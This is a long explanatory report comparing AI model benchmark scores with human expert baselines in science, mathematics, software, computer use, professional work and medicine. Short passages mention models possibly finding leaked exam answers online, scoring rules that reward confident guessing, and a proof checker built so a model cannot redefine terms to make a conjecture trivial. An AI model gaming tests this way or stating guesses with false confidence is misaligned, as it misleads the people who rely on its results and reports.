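The UK AI Security Institute also tested models on laboratory tasks. In one set of tasks, models wrote step-by-step protocols for experiments. Two grading models scored each protocol from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 meant that at least one essential component was missing, and the institute checked selected protocols in a real laboratory. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. On troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment has gone wrong, the institute reports that the best models were up to 90% better than human experts. They were weaker at long tasks. In a test of DNA design, they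 could find the pieces they needed in online databases but struggled to put together a complete design. The institute's shorter summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, says that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give.

The Virology Capabilities Test compares models with narrower specialists. Its questions combine text and images. Virologists who answered questions in their own areas, with internet access, averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic reported 56% for a version of Mythos 5 trained not to refuse such questions, and 57% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored 50% and Opus 4.8 scored 47%. All of these models scored about twice the specialists' average or more.

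### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam to be the last academic test of its kind that anyone would need. It has 2,500 questions, some with images, across dozens of subjects. Each question has a single, checkable answer, which Phan and colleagues intended to be impossible to find quickly on the internet. Nearly 1,000 specialists from about 500 institutions wrote the questions.

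*ReThinker* (2026), a paper on a method for scientific reasoning, classifies about 45% of the 2,158 text-only questions as mathematics, about 10% as computer science and about 10% as biology or medicine. Roughly a quarter of the questions are multiple choice and the rest require a short exact answer, so a model that guesses blindly will score only a few percent.

The builders chose questions that models failed. According to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a survey of reasoning tests, they first tested each submission automatically on frontier models, and human experts then reviewed the ones the models got wrong. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts at writing a question, and about 13,000 of these reached expert review.

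Because of this filter, the first scores understate what the models could do. The exam includes only questions that models had got wrong, whether from lack of knowledge or a one-off mistake. GPT-4o's score of 2.7% at the launch in early 2025 therefore measures its performance on the questions left after filtering, not on all the hard questions that experts think up. The best score on the full set at the time was o1's 8%. Another new model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 8.5%, according to a news digest with the same title as the exam, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026).

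The filtering did not use later models, so their scores are better evidence of the exam's difficulty. Stanford HAI reports that scores rose 30 percentage points in one year.

| Date | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | – |
| January 2025 | o1 | 8% | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | – |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | – |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
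| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 74.2% |

The last figure, 74.2%, comes from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 had tools, while the models that scored 8% in early 2025 worked from memory, so the two scores, though often compared, come from different kinds of test. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 web search, a program for fetching web pages, and the ability to write and run code, which together added 5.5 points to its score. Tools added 8.1 points for Opus 4.8 and 10.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in results that each company published for its own models. Without tools, scores rose from 8% to 59.0% in about 17 months.

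Web access makes it possible to cheat, because people discuss the exam's questions online. Anthropic blocked websites known to host these discussions, used another model to check the transcripts for signs that Mythos 5 had found an answer in one, and marked the confirmed cases wrong. Outside testing gives some support to Anthropic's figures. Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5 at 53%, but the model refused to answer 9% of the questions. If those refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 got about 58% of the remaining questions right, close to the 59.0% for Mythos 5.

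Some of the official answers to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are wrong, so a test-taker who answered every question correctly would score below 100%. Artificial Analysis has moved the original exam to its list of legacy tests and now uses HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

### The "90%" for human experts

There is no measured expert score for Humanity's Last Exam, so it is unknown whether models have passed human experts on it. Phan and colleagues wrote of a "significant gap" between models and "the expert human frontier", but they appear never to have given the exam to a group of people and counted the right answers. The version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), doesn't provide an expert score either. Stanford HAI describes the exam as "built to be hard for AI and favorable to human experts", but its chart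 of scores on the exam has no line for human experts, although its GPQA chart does.

A figure of about 90% for human experts still circulates. *ReThinker*, for example, reports a large gap between models and human experts, whose "average accuracy" it puts above 90%. It cites Phan and colleagues for the exam as a whole but no study in which people took it, and the figure can't be traced further. One guess is that it comes from a mix-up with MMLU. The abstract of Phan and colleagues' paper uses the phrase "over 90% accuracy" for language models' scores on MMLU, and MMLU's own estimate for experts is 89.8%. The figure may also have begun as a guess about how well a question's author would do.

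Whatever its origin, 90% can't be the score of a typical individual expert. Take a mathematician who gets every mathematics question right, which is already far beyond any real mathematician, given how specialised the questions are. Mathematics makes up 45.2% of the text-only questions. To reach 90% overall, this person would need to get

(0.90 − 0.452) / (1 − 0.452) ≈ 0.82

or 82% of everything else, including the medicine, the computer science and the humanities.

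The figure might instead describe a composite in which specialists answer only the questions in their own fields, as they did for GPQA, but results on other tests are evidence against this. When researchers gave hard questions to specialists in the relevant field, the average was 22.1% in virology, 38% and 48% on the AI Security Institute's tests, and 65% on GPQA. Even on GPQA Diamond, whose builders favored questions that experts had answered correctly, the average was 81.2%. There is no particular reason to expect a higher average on an exam whose builders sought the hardest questions that specialists could write.

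Specialists' scores have not been measured, so it is unknown whether a score of 74.2% is above or below theirs. Models passed specialists during 2026 if specialists would score 65% in their own fields, as on GPQA, but are still well behind if specialists really would score 90%. A fairly inexpensive study could reduce this uncertainty. Having two specialists answer each of a few hundred questions they had not seen before would give a composite score with a standard error of about 3 points, and would probably reveal more errors in the answer key.

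### Breadth, recall and short answers

All these tests cover more than any one person knows, and the expert figures for MMLU and GPQA combine the scores of people from different fields. A single language model takes the whole test, so when it outscores these combined figures, it has matched specialists in many fields at once.

Breadth of this kind is useful, for instance to someone who doesn't know which field a problem belongs to. It also helps a model look more expert than it is when the human score comes from people working outside their subjects. But breadth can't fully explain the recent results, because Mythos 5 scored two and a half times as high as the virologists, who answered questions in their own areas and could use the internet.

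The tests grade only the final answer, so the scores don't show how much of the models' advantage comes from recall rather than reasoning. A person with a PhD has read a few thousand papers at most and has forgotten much of what was in them. Models are trained on far more text, which helps them on questions that depend on an obscure fact. Many questions on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam also need several steps of reasoning, so memory alone isn't enough. The gain from web search on Humanity's Last Exam suggests that missing facts still cause some errors, although the same runs allowed code execution, which may account for part of the gain.

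The scoring rules also reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes that Humanity's Last Exam gives no credit for "I don't know". An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 of a mark on average, so a model trained or selected for high scores will answer every question. A human expert who did this at work without saying which answers were guesses would soon lose people's trust.

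The exam also measures calibration error, which is the gap between a model's stated confidence in its answers and the share it gets right. A model that claims 90% confidence throughout and gets 15% right has a calibration error of 75 percentage points. In mid-2025 most models had errors above 70 points, meaning they almost always gave wrong answers with high confidence. News reports on the exam usually give only the accuracy.

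All of these tests consist of separate questions with answers that someone already knows. That excludes most of what a working scientist does, and models do much worse on tests that include more of it. CritPt is a set of 70 physics challenges, each written by active researchers to resemble an entry-level research project. A machine can still check the answers, but reaching them takes more steps. Mythos 5 scored 28.6% on CritPt in June 2026, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 27.1%. Anthropic gives no human score for CritPt, so the result is not evidence that physicists would do better. It does show that a model can do well on "graduate-level" questions and score far lower on problems that resemble research, since Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond.

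## Mathematics, from school problems to unsolved ones

Language models have moved from exam questions to research more clearly in mathematics than in any other subject. In 2021 the best system got almost half of a set of school word problems wrong, and in 2026 models settled questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades.

Those word problems made up GSM8K, on which top models scored above 90% within two years, according to the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions. A perfect score is hard to reach, partly because some questions are invalid. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed one question, although it is something of a trick question and people get it wrong too.

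MATH, the set of high-school competition problems, took a little longer. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%. In September 2024, OpenAI reported 94.8% for o1 and 60.3% for GPT-4o, which was four months old. The o1 score is about five points above the olympiad gold medallist's 90%, but the medallist had a time limit, so the lead is weak evidence about which is better at mathematics. With scores this high, MATH had become too easy to separate the best models.

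The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), on which o1 averaged 74% and GPT-4o averaged 12%, has 15 questions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works. New questions appear every year, which helps testers avoid problems that a model has seen in training. *MathArena* (2025) used 162 problems from seven newly released competitions. The best models, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, outperformed the top 1% of human participants.

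### Final answers and proofs

GSM8K, MATH and the AIME grade only the final answer. This makes scoring easy and objective, but a solver can reach a correct answer without knowing why it is correct. For example, someone asked for the sum of the first 500 odd numbers can work out the first few sums, 1, 4, 9 and 16, notice that they are squares, and answer 500², or 250,000. That guess is right, but a pattern can hold for many cases and then fail. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

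A proof has to rule out such exceptions by showing that the claim holds in every case. A qualified reader usually checks it, looking for gaps and deciding how many marks an incomplete argument deserves. If the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step instead.

The difference was large in 2025. On that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs, the models in *MathArena* scored below 40%.

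### The olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, and each country can send up to six. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems. Each problem is worth up to seven points, for a maximum score of 42. About 8% of contestants win gold.

Google DeepMind reached a silver-medal score of 28 points in 2024 with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days. A year later, an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model worked in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limit. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*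 that the olympiad's coordinators graded the model's proofs by the criteria they applied to students.

OpenAI also announced a score of 35 points in 2025, for an experimental model that worked without tools or internet access, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. OpenAI did not take part in the official programme, and the olympiad's coordinators did not grade its solutions.

The official grading is strong evidence that Google DeepMind's proofs were correct, but weaker evidence that the model and the students worked under equal conditions, because the coordinators did not examine the system or how Google DeepMind ran it. Deep Think explored several possible solutions in parallel. It also had a curated collection of solutions to other problems and some general hints on olympiad technique. Students prepare with similar material but can't bring it into the exam.

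Although both AI systems earned gold-medal scores in 2025, 26 of the 630 contestants outscored them, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025). Both systems failed the sixth problem, about tiling a 2025 × 2025 grid. It was also very hard for the students, of whom 569 got no points and only six solved it completely.

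These systems got 35 points, while the models in *MathArena* got less than 40% of the marks, partly because these systems were experimental versions. The amount of computation probably mattered as well. Google DeepMind (2026) found that Deep Think's scores on olympiad-level problems rose steadily as it did more computation before answering. By January 2026 a newer version reached about 90%, as graded by human experts.

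The first perfect AI scores came in July 2026, at the olympiad in Shanghai. Huawei and RedNote, a Chinese social media company, each announced a score of 42 points. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that seven of the 666 students also got full marks. Companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. RedNote said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that it sent its solutions to the organisers for grading. An investor, Deedy Das, gave the same problems to four other systems, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that each scored 42 points, but official graders did not mark those solutions.

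RedNote got the score by running its model, dots-note-3.0, in a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and repeated attempts. According to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026), the scaffold had the model generate proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. Students have only pen and paper. The result is therefore a fair measure of what the whole system can prove but a poor measure of the model by itself, although news reports such as Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) credited the score to the model. The olympiad also can't rank the AI systems against the seven best students, because all of them reached the maximum.

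### FrontierMath and its human competition

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, when GSM8K and MATH no longer separated the leading models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its unpublished problems, and the first models tested solved fewer than 2% of them. The original 300 problems fall into three tiers, from hard undergraduate questions to exploratory problems a doctoral student might meet early on.

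FrontierMath grades answers rather than proofs. The model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), and the hardest take days. Model scores depend considerably on how the test is run. OpenAI reported 32% for its o3-mini model, while Epoch AI got 11% with its own scaffold, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

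To get a human score, Epoch AI held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025. About 40 people took part, some with doctorates and others undergraduates with very strong competition records. They formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 questions. They could use the internet and write code but could not use generative AI. The winning team got $1,000. Seven of the questions were general, and the other 16 were research-level problems in four fields, chosen to suit the experts present.

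Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% of the questions and that OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. Together, the teams solved 35%, counting a question as solved if any team got it right. Epoch AI also reweighted the results, because the competition had a larger share of research-level questions than the full benchmark did. The verdict on the model changes with the human figure:

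| Human figure | Human score | o4-mini | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 22% | Model ahead by about half a question |
| Upper end of the teams' usual range | 26% | 22% | Model behind by one question |
| All teams together | 35% | 22% | Model behind by three questions |
| Average team, reweighted | 30% | 37% reweighted; 19% measured on the full benchmark | Model ahead on one figure, behind on the other |
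| All teams together, reweighted | 52% | As above | Model behind on both |

With 23 questions, the standard error on the model's 22% is almost 9 points, so its lead over the average team could easily be luck. The 35% committee score allows people up to eight attempts at each question, while o4-mini had one. But no team had experts in all four advanced fields, so the average understates what a well-chosen team could do. Epoch AI judged a fair human score to be 20% to 30% on the competition and 30% to 50% on the full benchmark. The reweighting is doubtful, because it nearly doubles o4-mini's measured score on the full benchmark.

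The time limit probably also lowered the teams' scores. Even if members split up the questions, each question got less than an hour of one person's time, and most were from the research-level tier. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. A longer competition might well have changed the result, but models soon exceeded the disputed scores.

### The hardest tier

In July 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4 to FrontierMath, with 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent several weeks on a small piece of research and turned the result into a question with a checkable answer. The best model at the time scored about 5%. Epoch AI suggested then that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades, according to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026).

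GPT-5 Pro reached 13% later in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 97.6% for the model of that name, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.8% for Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the current problems private, so 97.6% is consistent with solving 40 of the 41. GPT-6 Astra also solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved in any earlier run. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

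The first and last scores in this record come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June 2026. The errors in the original version can't explain much of the rise. By launch, models had solved only three of the original 50 problems across all runs. Even if all three were among the 31 problems that needed no change, models would have solved only about 10% of those 31.

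OpenAI's role is a more serious concern, because it paid to develop FrontierMath and can see part of it. It had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro had solved were among the 20 that OpenAI could not see. GPT-6 Astra missed so few problems that it must have solved nearly all the hidden ones.

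No group of people has a published score on Tier 4. The competition at MIT used only the lower tiers, and the problem writers' knowledge of their own answers does not show how well they would do on each other's problems. It is very unlikely that any one mathematician could score 97.6%, because the problems cover number theory, topology, algebraic geometry and other fields. It is unknown how specialists would do in their own fields with several days for each problem.

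### Problems that no person has solved

The human score on open problems is zero by construction, because the list leaves out every problem people have already solved. This is a stronger version of the filter that lowered the outsiders' score on GPQA Diamond. An AI solution exceeds all previous human attempts at that problem, but because of this filter, it doesn't show that the model is better than people at mathematics in general. It is more useful to ask how often models succeed, what it costs and how much the results matter to mathematicians.

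Three results from 2026 show different ways of checking a solution when no answer key exists:

- **The unit distance conjecture.** In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). The proof was 18 pages long, and a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked.
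- **The Jacobian conjecture.** This conjecture concerns maps that send each point to another by polynomial formulas. It holds that if a certain determinant of the map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, another set of polynomials can reverse the map. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found using Claude Fable 5. Anyone can check such a counterexample with routine algebra, by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place.
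- **Ten problems in August.** OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all of them open for at least a decade. It released Lean proofs with the 249 pages of manuscripts, and the computer check found no unproven steps, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems*.

These checks show that the results are correct, but not how often models fail. OpenAI acknowledged also trying other major problems without success, and eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company did not disclose how many. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduces a benchmark that counts failures as well as successes. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult, all open in August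 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help, in one attempt costing at most $300. The checker compares the model's statement and definitions with a trusted copy, so that a model can't succeed by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five with larger budgets and repeated attempts, at a total cost of over $220,000. The 3% may understate its mathematical ability, since a model that finds a correct argument still has to write it in Lean within the budget. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, many of them through a large set of proofs that OpenAI released that month. That count includes solutions by anyone, at any cost, so it isn't comparable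 to a single model's 3%.

First Proof used problems that mathematicians had recently solved in their own research but had not published. Thirty expert referees graded the AI proofs without knowing who had written them, and the best system solved six of ten. Castelvecchi's report in *Nature* was headlined *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026), but the comparison favoured people because the project accepted only problems that their contributors had solved. The mathematicians as a group therefore had ten out of ten before the test began. A list of open problems has the opposite bias, because it includes only problems that nobody has solved. In addition, no single mathematician attempted all ten First Proof problems under the same conditions.

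As of July 2026, even the most impressive AI results in mathematics had applied known techniques, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to existing methods, but he regards the unit distance result and two others as a watershed. Mathematicians have also begun to use the models in their own work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

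## Professional work compared with professionals

Tests of professional work can't rely on an answer key because a task can have more than one good result. Two accountants, for example, can write different and equally good reports from the same books. Testers use four main substitutes for an answer key, each with its own errors.

| Method | What counts as success | How the score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
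| Automatic checks of software | The program passes a set of tests | The tests may miss a fault, or reject a good solution that the test writer did not foresee |
| Blind preference | An expert prefers the model's product to a person's without knowing which is which | Polish may outweigh accuracy, style may reveal the source, and the better of two products may still be unusable |
| Rubric | The product meets enough of a list of requirements | A poor product can meet the list, and a good one can succeed in ways the list omits |
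| Acceptance by a client | A reviewer judges that a reasonable client would accept the work | The result depends on the reviewer's idea of a client, and nearly finished work earns nothing |

### Repairing software

SWE-bench Verified automatically checks a model's work on 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of an issue, such as a bug, that the project's developers later fixed. It edits the code, and a program then runs tests that the model has not seen.

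SWE-bench's hidden tests can be unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes one of the original 2,294 tasks, whose test requires a warning worded exactly as the developers agreed in a discussion the model can't read. For the Verified version, 93 software developers screened the tasks, with three reviewing each one, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still puts the error rate at 5% to 10%. The tests can also be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers accepted AI fixes at a rate about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. The tasks are also small, and Epoch AI reports, based on the screeners' estimates, that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them in under an hour.

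Stanford HAI is the source of two very different scores for the start of 2026. The first is the best model's score as a percentage of the human score, which rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. News reports such as The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) repeated this figure. The second is the share of tasks solved when every model runs in the same simple scaffold. The leading model in February 2026, Claude 4.5 Opus, solved 76.8%.

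Stanford HAI doesn't give the value or source of the human baseline in the overview, the SWE-bench section or the appendix. If solving 76.8% of the tasks was 95% to 100% of the baseline, the baseline was between 77% and 81%, although the chart may use a run with a different scaffold. A baseline in that range is hard to explain, because the developers' own fixes pass the tests by design, which would make the baseline 100%, and the 93 screeners judged the tasks rather than solving them. The "close to 100%" figure is therefore not good evidence that models had caught up with programmers, and 76.8% is the better figure to quote for that date.

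By June 2026, the plain score was also close to 100%. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (van Weelie, 2026) gives Anthropic's reported score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, and Agentpedia lists 95.5% for Mythos 5, averaged over five trials. If 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty, these scores are about as high as a model could get by solving tasks correctly, and leaked tasks may have raised them. On SWE-bench Pro, which requires larger changes to the code, the same two models scored about 80%.

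### Operating a computer

OSWorld tests whether a model can use ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Its 369 tasks involve desktop programs, websites and files, and some require several programs. A script checks the state of the computer at the end of each task.

The human score of 72.4% comes from computer science students who had not used the software before and took a median of about two minutes per task. It is a fair baseline for a capable newcomer, but someone who uses spreadsheets every day would probably do better on the spreadsheet tasks.

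The best models solved about 12% of the tasks when the test was new, and Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 66.3% by the time of Stanford HAI's survey. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then scored 75.0%, according to the software vendor Arahi AI, which suggested that this might be the first time a general-purpose model had outperformed people at navigating software. GPT-5.4's lead over the students was 2.6 points, which is effectively a tie because the standard error of the difference is about 3 points with 369 tasks. R&D World (2026) lists 85.0% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, which is 12.6 points, or about four standard errors, above the students.

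The recent scores are for OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the test, while the students took the original. If broken tasks lowered the students' score, they would have done better on the repaired version, but the repairs would have to account for most of the 12.6 points to change the result.

OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor, leaves models more room to improve. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The students never took this version, so the closeness of their 72.4% to Astra's 72.6% is a coincidence.

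### GDPval: one product against another

The best-known comparison across professions is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. These are mostly the occupations with the highest total pay among those done largely on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

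For 220 of the tasks, graders from the same occupation compared unlabeled work by a model and a professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. Towards AI's *TAI #183* gives rates of 12.4% for GPT-4o and 38.8% for GPT-5, and, in December 2025, 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 74.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro.

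Because ties count in the model's favour, equality lies above 50%. If a share t of comparisons end in ties and each side wins half of the rest, the model's score is

t + (1 − t)/2 = 0.5 + t/2

With ties in 10% of comparisons, a model exactly as good as the professionals would win or tie 55% of them. The 47.6% score was therefore further below equality than a comparison with 50% suggests. The 70.9% score is above equality unless more than 40% of the comparisons were ties.

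The graders also agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Suppose, as a simplification, that there are no ties and that each grader independently picks the better product with probability a. Two graders then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and setting this to 0.71 gives a ≈ 0.82. Even a model that did better work on every task would then score only about 82%. Such errors pull every score towards 50%, which understates the gap between the model and the professionals, whichever is ahead.

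Some graders may also have guessed which work came from a model. Patwardhan and colleagues removed names from the files but did not change the style, and OpenAI's models often used em dashes, while Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Appearance also affected the results, as GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. A general prompt telling it to check its work, including how the pages looked, raised its win rate by five points.

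GDPval's omissions limit the result more than its grading does. The request contains all the context, and the model submits its work once, without asking a colleague questions or making revisions. Models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. A win rate of 70.9% is good evidence that a model can produce a well-specified document at a professional level, but much weaker evidence that it can do a job that involves finding out what the client wants.

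Many later results come from GDPval-AA, which reports points instead of a win rate against professionals. Vellum, a software company, lists scores from the second version of GDPval-AA of 1853 points for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 1711 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These points rank the models but don't measure how either compares with a person.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

In October 2025, when the best GDPval score was 47.6%, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best AI system completed 2.5% of the 240 projects in the test, or about six. The projects came from past work that the researchers bought from freelancers, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. Together they represent over 6,000 hours of work, worth more than $140,000.

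Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, so they asked trained reviewers to judge each product as a whole. A project counted as complete if the AI product satisfied the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations | Freelance projects in 23 categories |
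| Human time per task | 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average, median 11.5 |
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, slides and other office products | Design, animation, architecture, video, games and data analysis |
| What the grader sees | Two products without labels | An AI product beside a known human reference |
| Best score, autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The criteria are more alike than the scores suggest, since both tests give credit for matching the human product. Length is one obvious difference. Suppose a project is a chain of seven-hour pieces, and a model does each piece acceptably with probability 0.476, independently of the others. For a project of average length the chance of success would be

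0.476^(28.9/7) ≈ 0.05

or 5%, which is not far from the real result. But a few very long projects raise the average. For a project of median length the same calculation gives 30%, and half of the projects are no longer than that, so length alone predicts an overall score of at least 15%.

The kind of work probably explains much of the rest. Models were already fairly strong in software, research and writing, and Mazeika and colleagues deliberately covered areas outside these. They also left out back-end programming, because reviewers could not easily evaluate it in a web browser. To make an animation or a building plan, a model has to notice visual faults in its own output, and GPT-5's formatting errors on GDPval suggest that models of that period were poor at this. The standard was also stricter, since a client will reject a product with one serious flaw, even though such a product can win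 a comparison.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their reviewers agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because two reviewers who each rejected 97.5% of products at random would agree 95% of the time. The low score still seems sound, because a large number of products would need to change category to alter it much. However, it describes the systems of October 2025 and shouldn't be used to judge the models of late 2026.

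### Doctors and diagnosis

Medicine has some of the most careful comparisons. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. They randomly assigned the doctors to use either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from used a rubric to score the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps.

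Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who had only their usual sources (95% confidence interval 2 to 30 points). The interval is wide because the study used few cases. Perhaps the doctors gained so little from GPT-4 because they didn't trust its answers when these conflicted with their own, or because they didn't know how to prompt it. When GPT-4 worked alone, the researchers had written the prompts.

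Part of the doctor's job has also been done before a written case is presented. Someone has already examined the patient, chosen which findings to record and left out most of the irrelevant ones. The result measures reasoning from a good summary, and the doctors' 74% is their score on that task under time pressure.

### Executive decisions

Many professional tests have no human score. Stanford HAI lists top AI scores in early 2026 of 77.1% on tax questions, 73.4% on questions about court decisions and 63.3% on the tasks of an entry-level financial analyst. Without scores from accountants, lawyers or analysts, these results can't show whether AI or professionals perform better.

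*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models on 413 questions about European business decisions and concluded that all six fell short of the professional standard. Forty-seven specialists in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote the questions from cases they had worked on. Each specialist also wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should contain.

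Two specialists graded every answer without knowing its source. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including reasoning and knowledge of local rules, marked it against the checklist, and ranked the answers. An answer counted as solving a question if its average quality score was at least 3 and it met at least 60% of the checklist. Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the questions, GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%, and Mistral Large came last with 18.4%. Answers written by human experts scored 92.4%.

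The human score has a serious weakness. It covers only 33 questions, and the experts who answered them had also written the questions and the checklists, so a high score (94.9% of items met) was to be expected. Other specialists in the same field who had not seen the checklists would provide a fairer figure.

The way questions were selected also put the models at a disadvantage. Question writers had to revise each question or its checklist until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the items, which took about 30 attempts on average. The 60% pass mark exaggerates the gap between the experts and the models. Fable 5 met 61.9% of checklist items on average, so many of its answers probably passed or failed by a single item. On the five quality scores, the experts averaged 4.33 and Fable 5 averaged 4.14.

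The rankings are better evidence that the experts outperformed the models, because they don't depend on a pass mark. Graders ranked the expert's answer above all six models' answers 74% of the time, compared with the 14% expected by chance. The graders had the author's checklist, which may have influenced them but seems unlikely to explain so large a margin. On these 33 questions, people who knew the case wrote better advice than the models did, though how much better is unclear. The models also had to answer from a single prompt, without tools or files.

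Arnal and colleagues also tried a language model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, as the grader. It ranked the models in the same order as the human graders did but exaggerated the differences, raising Fable 5's quality score to 4.54 and lowering Mistral Large's from 3.04 to 2.72. Two human graders' quality scores for the same answer correlated at only 0.29, while their checklist marks correlated at 0.52. A checklist therefore makes grading more consistent, but it favours whoever wrote it.

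### Forecasting

In forecasting contests, contestants give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. This avoids disputes over grading rubrics, and no model can have seen the answers in training because the events happen after the forecasts are made.

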